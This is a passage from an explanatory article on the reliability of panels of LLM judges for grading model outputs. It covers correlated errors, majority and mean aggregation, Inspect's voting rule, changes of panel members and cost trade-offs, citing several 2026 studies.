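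Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. Models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than unrelated ones, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation. Giving more weight to accurate judges barely helped. The best stable weighting method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent.

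Other tests also found little benefit from pooling verdicts over using the best single judge. The best of ten three-judge panels in *SLMJury* (2026) was right on 89.61% of items, against 89.55% for the best single judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of several judges' scores did not significantly beat the most accurate judge on any of seven datasets.

These comparisons are a little unfair to panels, because a researcher can identify the best judge only with labelled answers. Kohli's nine judges were right on 67.5% of MNLI items on average, so the panel gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random. Han and Kim's majority vote also scored between its best and worst members. A researcher without labels can reasonably use a panel to reduce the risk of picking a bad judge, but one with labels may do as well with the best judge alone, which is usually cheaper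 to run.

### Agreement as a proxy for correctness

All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items.

Agreement can be even weaker evidence of correctness on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to graduate-level science and competition maths questions, 50 per model for each question. Answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be right, but the rank correlation was only between 0.20 and 0.59. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

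Ding also compared models from different providers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of the 46 shared science questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those. Chance would have produced about five matches. The sample is small, and some questions may have faulty answer keys. The models were answering questions, not grading, but a judge that would make the same mistake as the candidate is likely to mark that mistake correct.

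Trying to make judges agree can be wasted effort. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made judges agree more with each other but not more with people. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), which used judges to predict the results of A/B tests, recommends measuring how well the judges agree with the truth before drawing conclusions from their consensus. Its 16-vote panels were worth about 1.9 to 2.6 votes.

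### When panels do help

In one favourable case, *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) had models from different families solve each problem without seeing the candidate answers, instead of grading those answers. Liu then selected the answer most of the models agreed on. On 30 competition problems, this chose the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for taking the most common of one model's 12 attempts and 30.0% for having a model score the attempts.

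The answers to these problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so models that make mistakes usually give different numbers, and the right answer can win with only a few votes. Liu found that this protection was much weaker on ten-option multiple-choice questions, where all the models chose the same wrong answer 14.3% of the time. A pass-or-fail verdict can be wrong in only one way, so judges that err on the same item always agree. If a benchmark has short answers but no answer key, having several models solve each question may work better than having them grade the candidate's solution.

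For ordinary grading, labelled answers help a researcher pick judges that complement each other. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, added a judge only if its verdicts improved predictions beyond what the chosen judges already provided, and used some judges only for certain kinds of item:

| Task | Best single judge | All judges | Selected judges | Average cost of selected judges, in calls |
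|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths reasoning | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.9 |
| MATH-500 | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 |
| LLMBar | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |

Using every judge helped on the two maths tasks and hurt slightly on the other two. On Chatbot Arena, the method stopped after one judge. The gain on LLMBar partly depends on knowing which of the benchmark's subsets an item comes from, which an ordinary set of answers wouldn't include. Li and colleagues also found that replacing at most two judges in a panel of the most accurate ones with less accurate judges that made different mistakes raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

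*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in a crisis, compared 455 three-judge panels with clinicians' labels and chose the one that agreed with them most. That panel had an average kappa of 0.732 with individual clinicians, while the average between clinicians was 0.640. The panel's figure is probably slightly high, because the panel was chosen and measured with the same labels. Taking the majority of three verdicts also removes some of the noise in a single grader's verdicts, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the judges are more expert than the clinicians.

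Labels also make weak judges useful. A judge that is right 30% of the time on two-way choices is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, if the researcher knows to reverse its verdicts. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) used labelled answers to calibrate the judges' combined verdicts, then found that keeping all the judges usually gave better estimates of how likely a verdict was to be right than keeping only the most accurate few. Before calibration, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy.

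### How Inspect combines grades

In Inspect, a researcher creates a panel by giving the grading function a list of models or by assigning several models to the grader role. According to UK AISI, each model grades the answer independently, and a grade wins only if more than half of the panel returns it. If no grade wins, Inspect leaves the item unscored. It keeps the individual votes in the item's record under `panel`.

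A judge whose reply has no readable grade loses its vote, but the number of votes needed stays the same. If two of three judges return "correct" and the third reply is unreadable, the item passes. If the two readable grades differ, the item has no score. An item also has no score when a researcher allows partial credit and three judges return three different grades. An earlier version of the rule accepted the most common grade even without a majority, and researchers can still select that version with `reducer="mode"`. A report should therefore name the rule used to combine the grades as well as the judges.

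The strict rule can inflate the score when a panel has only two judges. Suppose each judge passes 80 of 100 answers. They agree on 70 passes and 10 fails and disagree on the other 20. Inspect excludes the disagreements, so the reported score is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, although neither judge passed more than 80%. An odd number of judges avoids this problem for pass-or-fail grades, as long as every reply is readable.

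### Majority, mean or separate scores

A majority vote suits pass-or-fail grading and prevents one extreme judge from deciding the result. But it hides how strict each judge is, and it keeps any strictness or leniency that most of the judges share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more permissive than the stricter of two independent clinicians, so no vote among them could have reproduced that clinician's standard.

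A mean keeps more information when judges give marks on a scale, but it depends on how strict each judge is. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) found that stronger judges generally gave lower scores. If three judges give a candidate average marks of 8, 7 and 5, the mean is 6.7. If the strictest judge refuses to grade some items, the mean on those items rises to about 7.5, even though the answers haven't changed. Averaging also doesn't remove a tendency that the judges share. The three-judge panel in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) was consistently stricter than panels of human experts, and the researchers used 300 expert scores to calibrate it.

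Reporting each judge's verdicts separately is the best option for later comparisons. *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports each judge's scores alongside its three-judge consensus, and their rank correlations with the consensus were 0.95 to 0.97. If a provider retires one of three judges, another team can still compare new candidates with old ones under the two that remain. Readers can also calculate the majority or the mean from the separate verdicts, which they couldn't recover from a published average. Separate reporting takes no extra calls once the panel has run.

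Excluding a judge only from grading a related candidate can be unfair in a new way. Suppose an answer passes if a majority of three judges pass it. Without the related judge, that candidate's answers must pass both remaining judges, while other candidates' answers need to pass any two of three. It is safer to replace the related judge for every candidate, or to publish the results with and without it. *AlienBench* (2026) checks whether a candidate's rank changes when the judge from its own provider leaves the panel. It found no sign of self-preference in the ranks, but warns that the check misses score changes too small to alter them.

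### Changing a member of the panel

A panel of judges is a single measuring instrument, and replacing one judge changes it. Suppose three judges pass 60%, 70% and 80% of the same answers, and each stricter judge passes only answers that the more lenient ones also pass. If a judge that passes 78% replaces the strictest one and fits the same pattern, the share of answers passed by a majority rises from 70% to 78%, and the mean pass rate rises from 70% to 76%. Either change is large enough to reorder candidates with close scores.

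Changing a panel's members can change its verdicts, though the measured effect varies widely. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of AI judges in wargames, dropping one of four judges changed 3.8% of outcomes, while replacing a lone judge changed 7.9%. The paper notes that dropping a member is a smaller change than replacing the only judge. In the pairwise comparisons in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), removing one model family from a balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, and a panel with one judge related to a candidate differed from the balanced panel on 18.5%. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel raised its accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points. A new panel therefore needs a bridging run, just as a new single judge does.

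### The cost in calls

A panel of three judges takes three calls to grade each answer. A pairwise comparison in both orders takes six, and running it five times takes 30, so 1,000 comparisons would take 30,000 calls. The cost also depends on which models are used, as Verga and colleagues' inexpensive panel shows.

With pass-or-fail grades, a researcher needs to call the third judge only when the first two disagree, because two matching votes already form a majority. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Thinking agreed on 88.9% of verdicts. Calling Gemini 3.1 Pro only for the rest would have given the same majority verdicts with about 2.1 calls per item instead of 3. But Gemini's separate score would then cover only the disputed items.

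*CyclicJudge* (2026) rotates the panel across items, which reduces the cost to that of a single judge. With three judges and 300 items, each judge grades 100, and differences in strictness average out much as they would if every judge graded everything. The researcher has to shuffle the items first, or one judge might get all the maths questions. Rotation can estimate the panel's mean score for a candidate, but it can't give a majority verdict on an individual answer.

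Money may be better spent on human labels than on more judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asks people which of two chatbot answers containing advertising they prefer. The majority vote of eight judges predicted the human choice less accurately than one small model, Qwen3-8B, trained on human preferences.
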